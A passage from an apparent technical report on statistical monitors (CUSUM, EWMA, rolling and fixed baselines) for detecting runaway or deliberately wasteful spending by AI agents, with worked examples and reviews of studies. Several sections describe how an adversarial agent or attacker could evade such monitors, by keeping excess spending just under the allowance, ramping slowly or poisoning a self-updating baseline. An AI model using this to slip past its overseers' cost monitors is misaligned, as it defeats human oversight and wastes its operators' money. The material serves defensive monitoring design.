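If a test checks each reading separately, an attacker can add almost the full threshold to every reading indefinitely. A CUSUM accumulates the amount by which readings exceed the prediction plus an allowance k, so the attacker can use up the threshold only once. After that, any reading that exceeds the prediction by more than k triggers an alarm. Raising the threshold therefore increases the one-off excess but not the rate of damage the attacker can sustain.

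In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) compare CUSUM with a chi-squared test, which judges one measurement at a time. They tune both to a chosen false-alarm rate and derive upper bounds, for linear systems, on the harm an attacker can do without triggering either.

For an agent, the natural version of the measure is the greatest sustained excess spend per run that never raises an alarm, plotted against the mean time to false alarm. A healthy invoice run costs $1.04 on average. If an adversary could fix the cost of every run exactly, the limits would be:

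| Detector | Highest sustained cost per run, γ = 741 | Excess per run | Highest sustained cost per run, γ = 70,000 | Excess per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart | $2.41 | $1.36 | $3.41 | $2.37 |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5 | $1.16 | $0.11 | $1.16 | $0.11 |

Over 1,000 runs at γ = 741, the Shewhart chart allows about $1,360 of waste and the CUSUM about $110, plus the few dollars of its one-off allowance. The comparison assumes every run costs the same. Because logarithms compress the most expensive runs, uneven spending could cost more at the same score, so the operator should also keep a running total in dollars.

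Someone also has to act on the alarm. Murguia and Ruths mention earlier research on hidden attacks, which set off alarms but hardly change the alarm rate. Ramtin and colleagues count damage only up to the first alarm, which assumes that someone responds to it. An engineer who investigates a 0.9% rise and finds nothing obviously broken may well record another false alarm and restart the agent.

### What the operator can do

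The simplest improvement is to add a second CUSUM with a much smaller k. Suppose the operator runs one with k = 0.5 and another with k = 0.015, and sets each to average one false alarm every 20,000 runs, so that the pair still averages at least 10,000 runs between false alarms. By Siegmund's formula, a lasting shift then does at most about 110σ of damage, compared with 289σ for k = 0.5 alone and 77σ for a detector tuned in advance to the size of the shift. The pair takes 16 runs instead of 15 to detect a sudden 34% rise, which is a very small delay for such a large reduction in damage, though the maximum damage still grows with γ.

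An operator who does not want to choose the values of k can use the FOCuS algorithm. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, show that it is equivalent to running a CUSUM for every possible size of change at once. They designed it for data that arrives quickly and for limited computing power, and tested it on measurements from computer servers.

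Totals over a long period are easier to explain to an accountant. Over 10,000 runs, a healthy invoice agent spends about $10,400, with a standard deviation of about $31. A 0.9% rise adds $92, or three standard deviations, which is reasonable evidence of a change. But the $92 has already been spent by then, while a CUSUM tuned to that rise would have raised an alarm after an average loss of $24. A long total is therefore a backstop, but it counts dollars directly, so it also covers uneven patterns of spending that look harmless on the log scale.

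Both methods depend on an accurate baseline. If the operator estimated the centre of the log costs from 1,000 runs, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.9%, which is as large as the rise the methods are supposed to detect, and no choice of k can correct for this error.

Pooling data from many agents helps more, at least against an adversary that controls them all. For the company with 1,000 invoice agents and one false alarm a week, a separate detector for each agent limits the damage to 203σ per agent, or about $62,000 across the company. A single tuned CUSUM that monitors the average log cost of each round of runs limits it to 203σ for all the agents together, or about $62. That figure would be considerably higher if the agents' normal variation had shared causes, and pooling offers no protection if only one agent is affected.

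Urbina and colleagues also found that predictions at the water utility left an attacker less room when they used two closely correlated signals instead of one, provided that the attacker had compromised only one of them. An operator could similarly compare an agent's cost with something the agent doesn't control, such as the number of lines on the invoice. Comparing tokens with tool calls would be weaker, because an agent that is deliberately wasting resources can increase both.

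Hard caps, which stop an agent at a fixed amount regardless of the statistics, are almost useless against a 1% rise. To catch it, a cap would have to be within 1% of normal spending, where ordinary variation would keep triggering it. Caps are useful for limiting sudden large losses, while a CUSUM limits how long smaller ones can continue. Measuring damage in σ understates the money lost in very expensive runs. A single $100 run is only 16σ above the baseline, but it wastes more than four times as much as the worst slow rise does with a tuned detector in place. With a cap of $5 a run, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and γ = 10,000 would alarm by the second run at the cap, after about $8 of waste.

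### What the adversary would have to know

The theory assumes a very well-informed adversary. To choose the worst lasting shift, an agent would need to know that a monitor exists, what it measures, how much normal resource use varies and the mean time to false alarm. To avoid alarms, it would also need to know the detector's current score and control its own resource use precisely. Agents seem poorly equipped for that, since they forecast their own token use badly in Bai and colleagues' study.

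Raising average use slightly requires much less precision, since the random variation can stay as it is. But the agent has to follow the same policy in every run, and many agents start each run with no memory of the last one. The policy would then have to come from the model itself, from a file that persists between runs, or from a person who has taken control of the agent. At 10 runs a day, the 2,560 runs in the example would also take more than eight months, and the operator may well replace the model or rewrite its instructions in that time. A human attacker who has read the monitor's configuration is a more plausible adversary than an agent acting alone, which is a good reason to keep the settings and the current score where the agent cannot read them.

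Accidental escalation is easier to catch because its size does not depend on the detector's settings. A loop or a growing history usually keeps adding cost until the increase exceeds any reasonable k, as the 1% ramp does within about 15 runs. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions can accidentally cause a small, constant rise of the worst possible size, but the limits above still apply. The cause of an accident is also not deliberately hidden, so after an alarm the engineer can search the logs for the longer prompt, the repeated call or the growing notes file.

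## Choosing the baseline

The calculations so far have treated the invoice agent's normal cost as known, with a median of $1.00 a run and a σ of 0.293. A real operator has to estimate both from past data, and must first decide which data count as normal. There are five main options:

| Baseline | Standard of comparison | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference period | A set of past runs that someone has checked | Sudden and gradual rises since that period | Waste already present in the reference runs |
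| Rolling window | The latest runs, such as the last 14 | Large, sudden rises | Gradual rises, and small rises that outlast the window |
| Self-starting chart | Every run since the chart last restarted | Rises that follow a long healthy period | Rises that come soon after the start |
| Similar agents | The current costs of other agents doing the same work | A fault in one agent | A fault that all the agents share |
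| Prediction | The expected cost for this task, model and settings | Rises that the task does not explain | Rises that also alter the inputs to the prediction |

### Pooled and task-specific baselines

The baseline determines how large a rise looks, because the monitor divides every rise by σ. Suppose the invoice agent also starts to handle contracts and expense claims, and the operator keeps one baseline for everything. σ then includes the differences between tasks as well as chance variation. The median costs of Smékal's five coding tasks ranged from $0.11 to $1.16, and the standard deviation of their logarithms is 0.97. Adding the chance variation between repeats gives a pooled σ of about 1.0. If the invoice agent's new mixture of work varies as much, the same rises look much smaller:

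| Rise in cost | Size with σ = 0.293 | CUSUM delay in runs | Size with σ = 1.0 | CUSUM delay in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33σ | 80 | 0.10σ | 355 |
| 30% | 0.90σ | 12 | 0.26σ | 115 |
| 100% | 2.37σ | 3 | 0.69σ | 19 |

Both CUSUMs have k = 0.5 and average 741 runs between false alarms. Retuning k for the pooled data hardly helps, since a CUSUM designed for a rise of 0.69σ, the size of a doubling in that data, still takes about 18 runs to detect one. Pooling also raises the Shewhart chart's limit from 2.4 to 20 times the median cost, so only about one run in nine would cross it after a sixfold increase.

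A pooled baseline also produces alarms when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose an invoice costs $1 to process and a contract costs $10, and the share of contracts rises from 20% to 40%. The average log cost rises by 0.46, as much as if every task had become almost 60% more expensive, although the cost of each type of task is unchanged.

Separate baselines for invoices and contracts solve both problems. But each baseline then has less data, and a task that comes up twice a month may never have enough.

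### Predicting the cost of each run

A regression lets different tasks share data. The operator fits a formula to past runs, for example

expected log cost = a + b × ln(lines on the invoice) + an amount for the model + an amount for the settings,

and the monitor feeds CUSUM the difference between actual and expected log cost, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Statisticians call this a regression control chart, or a risk-adjusted chart in medicine, where the formula allows for how ill each patient was. If the formula predicts $2.20 for an invoice with 60 lines and $0.80 for one with 5 lines, a $2.20 run scores zero on the long invoice and 3.5σ on the short one (with σ still at 0.293).

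How well this works depends on the quality of the predictions. Smékal predicted a coding task's cost from four other tasks with a median error of 161%. A single trial run of the new task, costing $0.11, cut the error to 36%, and ten trial runs cut it to 25%. If prediction errors are roughly normal on the log scale, a median error of 36% combined with chance variation gives a σ of about 0.54. A CUSUM would then detect a doubling in about seven runs, compared with three using the task's own baseline and 19 using the pooled baseline. This estimate assumes every run is a new task. If the agent repeats a task whose cost the formula underestimates, the same error enters the sum every time and eventually causes a false alarm.

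The baseline formula should include only inputs that are fixed before the run starts and outside the agent's control, which rules out the number of tool calls. If the agent can choose how much to reason, that setting should also be left out, because including it would make high resource use look normal for an agent that always chooses the maximum.

### Comparing similar agents

A company with many invoice agents can compare each agent's cost with the others' median cost over the same period. This removes the effects of causes that all the agents share, such as a slow provider or a new price list. If shared causes account for half the variance in log cost, removing their effects reduces σ by 29%. A 30% rise in one agent's costs then equals 1.27σ instead of 0.90σ, and the mean detection delay falls from 12 runs to about seven.

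But the subtraction hides every fault the agents share, so the company still needs to monitor the average of all the agents against a fixed reference. The comparison also fails if the agents do different kinds of work. For example, an agent that receives only the long invoices will always look faulty.

### How many runs a baseline needs

A fixed reference period looks like the simplest option, but a small error in the baseline can greatly change the false-alarm rate. If the operator estimates the centre from m runs, its standard error is σ/√m. When the estimate is too low, every healthy run looks slightly expensive, and CUSUM adds up the difference. By Siegmund's formula, an error of one standard error has these effects on a CUSUM designed for 741 runs between false alarms:

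| Runs in the baseline | Error in the typical cost | Mean time to false alarm, centre too low | Mean time to false alarm, centre too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6% | 170 | 4,100 |
| 100 | 3% | 340 | 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 580 | 960 |

A centre that is too high reduces false alarms but slows detection. With the 25-run baseline, the mean delay in detecting a 30% rise would grow from 12 runs to 19.

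Errors in σ add to the problem. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* cites a realistic textbook example from Hawkins and Olwell in which estimating only the variance changed CUSUM's mean time to false alarm by a factor of about a hundred.

Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated 100,000 charts for each of several baseline sizes, estimating both the centre and the spread. Their CUSUM has upper and lower limits, monitors the average of five observations at a time, and should go 370 such samples between false alarms:

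| Samples in the baseline | Average over all charts | Range of the middle 80% of charts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 205 | 5 to 264 |
| 200 | 257 | 106 to 401 |
| 2,000 | 347 | 299 to 389 |

Even with 200 samples, one chart in ten gives false alarms more than three times as often as intended. *CUSUM Charts with Controlled Conditional Performance Under Estimated Parameters* (2016) concludes that making these differences small would take impractically large amounts of data. EWMA charts have the same weakness. *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated* (Jones, Champ and Rigdon, 2001) reports that estimating the parameters can make false alarms much more frequent while also making real changes harder to detect.

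The average time between false alarms across all charts can be misleading. In simulations by Huberts and colleagues, Shewhart charts with a five-sample baseline averaged 1,434 samples between false alarms, almost four times the intended 370, yet a tenth of them averaged 33 or fewer. A few charts with extremely rare false alarms had raised the overall average. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) therefore recommends stating a guarantee for the individual chart, such as a 90% chance that its mean time to false alarm exceeds a set minimum.

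*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) shows how to obtain such a guarantee. The operator treats the baseline runs as the full population and draws many new samples of the same size from them, with replacement. The operator calculates a centre, spread and threshold from each sample, then works out how far that threshold falls short of the one needed, with that centre and spread, to give the target mean time to false alarm in that population. The operator then adds to the actual threshold the shortfall that only 10% of the samples exceed. About nine in ten operators who do this will get at least the mean time to false alarm they wanted.

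Gandy and Kvaløy found that allowing for estimation errors in the baseline slows detection modestly. For an invoice agent with a 100-run baseline, allowing for errors in the centre alone would raise the threshold from 4.77 to about 6.0 and the mean delay in detecting a 30% rise from 12 runs to 15. At 10 runs a day, 100 runs take ten days to collect, though a company with 1,000 identical agents could collect them in minutes. The reference period should also cover the normal cycle of work, because a baseline from a quiet fortnight will produce alarms at the end of the month.

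### Self-starting charts

A self-starting chart needs no separate reference period. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, explain how it works. Let yₙ be the log cost of run n. After a warm-up of at least three runs, the monitor compares each new run with the mean ȳ and standard deviation s of all the earlier ones:

Wₙ = (yₙ − ȳₙ₋₁)/sₙ₋₁.

Early estimates of the mean and standard deviation are poor, so Wₙ takes extreme values more often than a normal variable would. Wₙ follows a scaled t distribution, so the monitor replaces each Wₙ with the normal value that has the same probability of being exceeded. If healthy log costs are normal, the converted scores are independent and exactly standard normal, and the ordinary CUSUM thresholds apply from the first score.

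Statisticians disagree about whether this removes the estimation problem. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer argued in 2015 that it does not, because two operators with different warm-up runs will have different false-alarm rates. Lombard and Hawkins reply that this difference would matter only if an operator reused the same warm-up runs after every alarm. The method requires new runs at each restart, so good and bad warm-ups average out.

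That answer suits a company with a thousand agents, which has many warm-ups at once, but it is less reassuring for someone with a single invoice agent. At 10 runs a day, the average wait for a false alarm is more than two months, and the operator may be stuck with a baseline from an unlucky warm-up for much of that time.

The new warm-up also creates a danger specific to runaway spending. If nobody repairs the fault after an alarm, the restarted chart's baseline will reflect the higher cost.

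A rise soon after the start can go undetected in the same way. Suppose costs rise 30% after only ten healthy runs. The first expensive run scores about 0.90σ, but each one raises the mean, and after eight runs the average score has dropped below k = 0.5. By then CUSUM has gained only about 1.5 on average, so it will probably never reach 4.77. After 100 healthy runs, the same rise would keep the average score above k for about 80 runs, which is ample time to detect it. A new agent therefore needs another safeguard at first, such as a baseline from similar agents.

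### How a rolling window absorbs a rise

A rolling window discards old runs, which keeps the baseline current when work or prices change. Suppose the monitor compares each invoice run with the mean log cost of the previous 14. If costs double, CUSUM usually raises an alarm at about the third run, when most of the window is still normal runs. But if costs rise by 30%, the average score drops below k from the eighth run, and by then CUSUM has risen by only about 1.4. After 14 runs at the higher cost, the window contains only those runs, so the agent looks normal again.

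A gradual rise is worse. The mean of the previous 14 runs reflects the typical cost 7.5 runs ago. If the agent's cost grows by 1% a run, or 0.034σ, the latest run is on average only 0.255σ above its baseline, no matter how long the growth continues. That is less than k, so the sum tends to fall by 0.245 a run and reaches the threshold only through a chance cluster of expensive runs. By Siegmund's formula, the mean wait is

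(e^2.91 − 2.91 − 1)/(2 × 0.245²) ≈ 120 runs.

After 120 runs, a typical run costs 3.3 times as much as it did originally, and the agent has wasted the cost of about 112 ordinary runs. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 26 runs, when the agent had wasted the cost of about four ordinary runs.

The formula assumes that scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. Random error in the 14-run mean increases the standard deviation by about 3.5%, which makes the alarm come slightly sooner. But consecutive scores are also dependent. An expensive run raises CUSUM once, then raises the baseline for the next 14 runs, which lowers their scores by the same total amount. The effects of chance clusters of expensive runs therefore partly cancel out, and the true wait is probably longer than 120 runs. The formula also leaves out the first 14 runs of growth, when the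 gap between cost and baseline is still widening.

A longer window makes slow growth easier to detect. With k = 0.5, the gap exceeds k only if the window covers at least 29 runs for growth of 1% a run, or nearly 300 runs for growth of 0.1% a run. The operator can also leave the most recent runs out of the baseline. If the 14-run window ends 50 runs before the present, growth of 1% a run produces a gap of about 2σ, but the baseline takes 50 runs longer to adjust to a legitimate change.

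### Poisoning the baseline

If a baseline updates itself, an attacker can distort it before the real attack, which security researchers call poisoning. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested poisoning on a detector of unusual network traffic, using data from the Abilene research network. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of attacks. After the attacker had added traffic that grew by 5% a week for three weeks, an attack had a 50% chance of going undetected. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that gradual poisoning like this needs much less added traffic than a short campaign and takes only moderately longer.

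*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) presents a robust version of the detector as a defence, which limits the influence of unusual observations. Robust statistics would help the invoice agent's monitor in some cases, because a few $50 runs can shift a mean a long way but barely move a median. Robust statistics would not help against steady growth, in which no single run is unusual. During the 1% ramp, the median of the previous 14 runs lags just as far behind as the mean does.

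Some retrained detectors are harder to poison. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested a neural network that learned the normal behaviour of a water treatment plant and was periodically retrained on data that had raised no alarm. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. Poisoning worked only for a small set of attack types and sizes, and it failed for all ten relevant attacks in the plant's data.

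Part of this resistance may come from the physical links between the plant's water levels, flows and pump settings. A false sensor reading has to agree with many others to go unnoticed. An agent's cost has no such constraints, so a monitor that tracks only cost is probably closer to the vulnerable case.

The operator can impose an external constraint. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studies detectors that compare data with a continuously updated average, and finds that external constraints can put a strict upper limit on what poisoning achieves. For the invoice agent, a simple constraint is to keep the rolling baseline no more than 10% above a fixed reference. An attacker who controlled costs exactly could then sustain at most about $1.27 a run without an alarm. The limit would be $1.16 with a fixed baseline, and there would be no limit with an unconstrained rolling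 baseline.

### Legitimate changes that look like faults

Many lasting rises in cost have a good reason. In Smékal's data, switching the model from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the average cost of a run from $0.117 to $0.561. This 4.8-fold increase is more than 5σ in the running example, and CUSUM would usually raise an alarm within two runs. Shorter instructions can also raise costs, though by less. When Smékal cut a full task description down to just what the user wanted, costs rose by about 30% on average and by 115% on one task. A manager who starts writing briefer requests could therefore set off the alarm.

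The provider may also change the model without the customer's knowledge. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) monitored 53 endpoints, the addresses through which customers' software reaches a model, for 23 days. They used very short prompts that the model was almost equally likely to answer with either of two first words, because even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. Eight endpoints showed lasting changes. The provider's public change log confirmed one of these, in which requests for one Mistral model began going to an entirely different model.

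At that rate, an endpoint would change about once every five months, or once every 1,500 runs for an agent that completes 10 a day. The sample included only cheap endpoints, so the rate may differ for the most expensive models. Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes in the models' answers and did not measure costs. Their test can still help an operator find out why costs have risen, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

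A firm may also order more output. If it gives the invoice agent twice as many invoices, the daily bill doubles while the cost per run stays the same. The operator can avoid a false alarm by monitoring cost per run and comparing the number of runs with the work ordered. But if the firm asks the agent to check every invoice twice, the cost per run will rise too.

### Resetting the baseline

After a legitimate change, the operator needs a new baseline, but a careless reset can include faulty data in it. Huberts and colleagues simulated charts that added every sample to the baseline unless it raised an alarm. In one test, each healthy sample had a one-in-ten chance of starting a fault, which then lasted until the next alarm. CUSUM started with a five-sample baseline and ended up averaging 178 samples between false alarms instead of the intended 370. When the operator could identify the cause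 of each alarm, find when it began and remove the faulty samples, the average was 344.

The faulty samples had pushed the estimated centre too high. On a two-sided chart this makes healthy samples look too low and causes false alarms. A chart with only an upper limit, like the invoice agent's, would become quieter and miss real rises. Huberts and colleagues conclude that updating a CUSUM's baseline is safe only if the operator knows the reason for an alarm and can find where the change began. A reset procedure for an agent could follow the same rule:

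1. When an alarm sounds, freeze the baseline so that no new runs enter it.
2. Estimate when the rise began from the last time CUSUM was at zero, and look for a change just before then in the model, instructions, tools, prices or work.
3. Record the reason, its date, the expected rise in cost and the person who approves the reset. The agent should have no access to this record. If nobody finds a reason, keep the old baseline and leave the alarm open.
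4. Check that the reason explains the whole rise. If the old setup is still available, run 25 past invoices through both setups. The average difference in log cost has a standard error of 0.293 × √(2/25), or 0.083, so the test measures the rise to within about 8%. If the new setting adds 50% but costs have doubled, the agent probably has a fault as well.
5. Move the old centre by the measured amount and use it provisionally, with a higher threshold, until about 100 runs under the new setup have provided a baseline of their own.
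6. Keep the old reference and continue to chart new runs against it.

The last step guards against a series of small resets. Five approved rises of 10% each add up to 61%, and a monitor that compares usage only with the latest baseline would miss this increase. The operator can set a limit on the total rise since the original reference, beyond which someone has to justify the agent's whole cost again. Keeping the original reference in tokens as well as dollars helps because prices change. After a change of model, the original reference is still useful for judging the budget, but the new model needs its own baseline for detecting faults.

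## Tests of sequential monitors on AI agents

Most of the detection delays in the previous sections were calculated from theory for an imaginary invoice agent. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested CUSUM or a similar method on real agents' spending. The closest studies either monitor token use with simpler rules or use CUSUM or EWMA to look for errors and unusual behaviour.

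### Monitoring token use

The closest test concerns attackers who make an agent waste tokens. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied tools that return padded results, which the agent rereads at every later call. Their detector compares each call's input token count with the previous call's. At its middle setting, it stops the run if the increase exceeds 10,000 tokens, or if it exceeds both 2,000 tokens and three times the size of the first call.

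On recorded attacks, a slightly modified version of this rule did much better than a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens:

| Rule | Average call at which it stopped the attack | Share of the attack that got through | False alarms in 1,050 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth since the last call | 2.33 | 5.1% | 0 |
| Fixed ceiling | 4.67 | 26.1% | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues modified the growth rule after seeing the original version raise two false alarms in 1,050 runs. They counted zero false alarms for the modified rule on the same runs, so that figure is probably too optimistic. At the original version's rate, the company with 1,000 invoice agents would get about 19 false alarms a day.

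The growth rule has no memory, so, like a Shewhart chart, it can miss repeated increases that each stay below its limit. One constructed attack added 9,999 tokens at every call and never triggered the rule, although other fixed limits stopped it at the third call. A CUSUM of the growth would probably have caught it too. But these attacks were large and took place within a single run, so they are weak evidence of how well a monitor would detect a lasting rise of 10% or 30% across runs.

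A monitor can also stop a run based on a forecast of its total token use. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 software-repair runs under seven token budgets. Stopping runs based on forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs reached their recorded end. They injected no faults, so the saving probably came from abandoning runs early when they would have exceeded the budget anyway.

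An agent's own judgement is a poor substitute for an outside monitor. *BAGEN* (2026) examined runs that used up their budget without solving the task. After using 60% of the budget, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) used resource data to look for several kinds of failure in groups of agents. It trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data and reproduces unusual data poorly. One version used only execution data, such as token counts, running time and the number of tools used. When a malicious website lured agents into following links repeatedly, this version caught 97% of the affected runs and flagged 8.6% of healthy ones. A language model that reviewed the agents' inputs and outputs caught about as many affected runs but flagged 87% of healthy ones.

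A false-alarm rate of 8.6% still means about one false alarm in every 12 runs, or nearly one a day for a single invoice agent. The autoencoder also did badly on attacks that mainly changed the content of the agents' work. When Solomon and colleagues poisoned a database that the agents relied on, the autoencoder flagged 80% of the affected runs and 75% of the healthy ones. The study evaluates complete logs and reports no detection delays, so it doesn't show how much money an alarm would have saved.

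### CUSUM on agents' behaviour

Dubey (2026) tested CUSUM in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*. The study covers 2,823 runs by agents built on three small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Dubey introduced a fault at a known step in many of the runs.

The monitor records three groups of measurements after each step: a numerical summary of the text, the model's uncertainty about its own tokens, and facts about the action, such as its type, duration and output length, and whether an error occurred. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the next step's measurements. Most of its connections are random and fixed, so training takes 1.7 seconds. The monitor then feeds the standardised size of the prediction error into a CUSUM like the invoice agent's.

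The monitor keeps a separate sum for each of the three groups of measurements and raises an alarm when any of them passes a threshold. To set the threshold, Dubey ran the monitor on a separate set of healthy runs, recorded the highest sum in each, and chose a level that only 5% of those runs exceeded.

Detection varied widely between types of fault, and between the nine collections of runs in the comparison:

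| Injected fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Cascades of tool errors | 17% to 100% (at least 55% in seven of nine collections) |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five collections |
| Malformed tool results | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

Loops and error cascades are the failures closest to runaway resource use, because each repeated call costs money. The monitor can detect a loop because the agent's text and actions become unusual, but it doesn't measure spending or total tokens, so it might miss an agent that works normally at twice the cost.

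The permitted false-alarm rate is also higher than in the earlier sections. If 5% of healthy runs raise an alarm, the mean time to false alarm is 20 runs, compared with 741 in the running example. The company with 1,000 agents would get 500 false alarms a day. A threshold that allowed one in 741 would detect fewer faults. Setting it by this method would take several thousand healthy runs, because only the rarest scores would determine it.

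#### When memory helps

Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a memoryless detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a step's values lie from their usual combination. In 1,002 runs with injected faults, CUSUM's advantage grew with the number of steps after the fault began. Its detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed, 14 points higher when four to eight followed, and 40 points higher when nine or more followed.

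This agrees with the theory and is encouraging for detecting runaway agents, since an unstopped loop produces many steps to observe. However, a version of the memoryless detector did better overall on some collections of short runs.

The neural network seems to matter less than how the monitor combines the prediction errors. In Dubey's simulations, most of the advantage came from keeping a separate sum of errors for each group of measurements and using the highest sum. A different network did even better with the same method. An operator might therefore get much of the benefit from a simpler prediction, such as the average token use at each step.

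Every monitor that relied on step-by-step prediction errors failed to detect gradual goal drift, probably because each step was still predictable from the ones before. A rolling baseline has the same problem with costs that rise by 1% per run.

#### When the model changes

Dubey compares monitors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 1 means every failed run scores higher than every healthy run, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

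Dubey calibrated the monitor on the model Qwen 2.5 and then used it on Llama 3.1 with the same tasks and tools. The AUROC was 0.527, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Without recalibration, a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but could not have made the monitor useful, because its scores barely distinguished failed runs from healthy ones.

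A cost monitor should be easier to recalibrate, since it may need only a new centre and spread. Even so, the result is a strong reason to check a baseline before using it with a different model.

Recalibration doesn't solve every problem. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of runs by other researchers' agents, the monitor had a respectable AUROC of 0.745, but at a permitted false-alarm rate of 5% it caught only 4.8% of the failures, no better than flagging runs at random. In 61% of the failed runs, the failure began within three steps of the end. Only 53 of the 771 failures began with nine or more steps remaining. The monitor caught 51% of these, compared with 17% for the memoryless detector.

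Injected faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Dubey collected 30 runs without injected faults, at a setting that made the model's output more random, and 11 of them failed. Seven stopped without finishing, three contained invented counts, and one gave an answer that its sources didn't support. The monitor caught one of the three runs with invented counts. Even with a baseline from the same setting, it flagged 36% of healthy runs. None of the 11 failures was a loop or an error cascade, so they provide no evidence about natural runaways.

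#### Simple checks against the monitor

For many faults, fixed checks worked better than statistics. One check recalculated the total in the agent's answer from its tool results. It caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor, on the same set of runs, caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 healthy runs (17%). Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share caught to 96%.

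Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures in that set, which gave the checks an unfair advantage on it. On 120 later runs, the checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the check for required calls, and again raised no false alarms.

These checks test whether an answer is right, but a run can reach the right answer and still cost far too much. Another check compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return, which comes closer to detecting the causes of runaway use. It flagged 44% of looping runs and none of 1,825 healthy ones, but it missed every error cascade. An operator could use such checks alongside a cost monitor, particularly to find out why an alarm sounded.

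In five live tests with looping agents, an automatic intervention ended the run after 10 steps instead of 30. The study doesn't report how much money early detection saves. If each step adds one unit of text and the agent rereads its full history every time, total input falls from 465 units to 55, an estimated saving of 88%.

### Simulated cost spikes

In *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, Shukla (2025) simulated logs from groups of agents and injected four kinds of anomaly: cost spikes (sudden increases in tool use), goal drift, unsafe behaviour and sudden negative feedback from users. Shukla's detector, AMDM, combines EWMA limits on several scores with a joint test for unusual combinations of those scores.

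The paper tabulates results only for goal drift:

| Method | Mean delay | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| EWMA alone | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Joint test alone | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
| AMDM | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The detection delays for cost spikes appear only in a chart, where AMDM is again the fastest. When each method was set to catch 95% of anomalies across all four kinds, the false-positive rate was 7.5% for AMDM, 10.4% for the joint test, 12.2% for EWMA and 18.6% for fixed thresholds.

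These results are weak evidence about real spending. The ranking comes from simulations, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for AMDM's advantage over fixed thresholds, with 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across anomaly types in the text but 6.7 seconds for goal drift in the table. Shukla also describes 8,400 events from two weeks of a real workplace assistant's logs, in which two people marked the anomalies, but reports no separate results for these events.

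AMDM also compares each measurement with its recent values, so its EWMA limits could miss a slow escalation, as a rolling baseline can.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) ran simulations that monitored the content of agents' answers. Fixed limits raised alarms when agents learned legitimately, while adaptive limits missed an agent that slowly turned against the group.

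### Clock time and agent speed

CUSUM subtracts k once per observation, however much time has passed. Some other monitors give old evidence less weight as time passes. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) tested how such a monitor behaves when agents act faster or slower than its designer assumed.

Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of a debugging agent through a monitor with a "frustration" score. Errors and similar events raise the score, which then decays towards its normal level with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm after every action for which the score is at least 0.7. The recordings contained no times, so Modgil inserted equal gaps between actions:

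| Gap between actions | Runs in which the score reached 0.7 | Median alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 seconds | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 seconds | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 seconds | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The agent behaved identically in every row. In a separate test with a small, fast model, the median gap was 1.53 seconds, which would make the alarm sound almost constantly. An agent that waits for slow software tests or human approval could easily leave gaps of more than a minute, and the same alarm would then almost never sound.

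A simpler monitor in the same study adds 0.15 to a running total for each error, and the total halves every 150 seconds. The alarm level is 0.7. With 60 seconds between actions, the total keeps 76% of its value from one action to the next, so even if every action fails, it can never exceed 0.15/(1 − 0.76), or about 0.62. With 1.53 seconds between actions, an error rate of just over 3% is enough to push the average total past 0.7 in a long run.

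Modgil also ran a CUSUM that counted errors per action, and it gave exactly the same alarms at every speed. Those alarms were not necessarily accurate, because the reference value was 0.10 errors per action, and the CUSUM would eventually raise an alarm for any agent that normally made errors more often than that. In the recordings, between 9% and 64% of actions produced errors.

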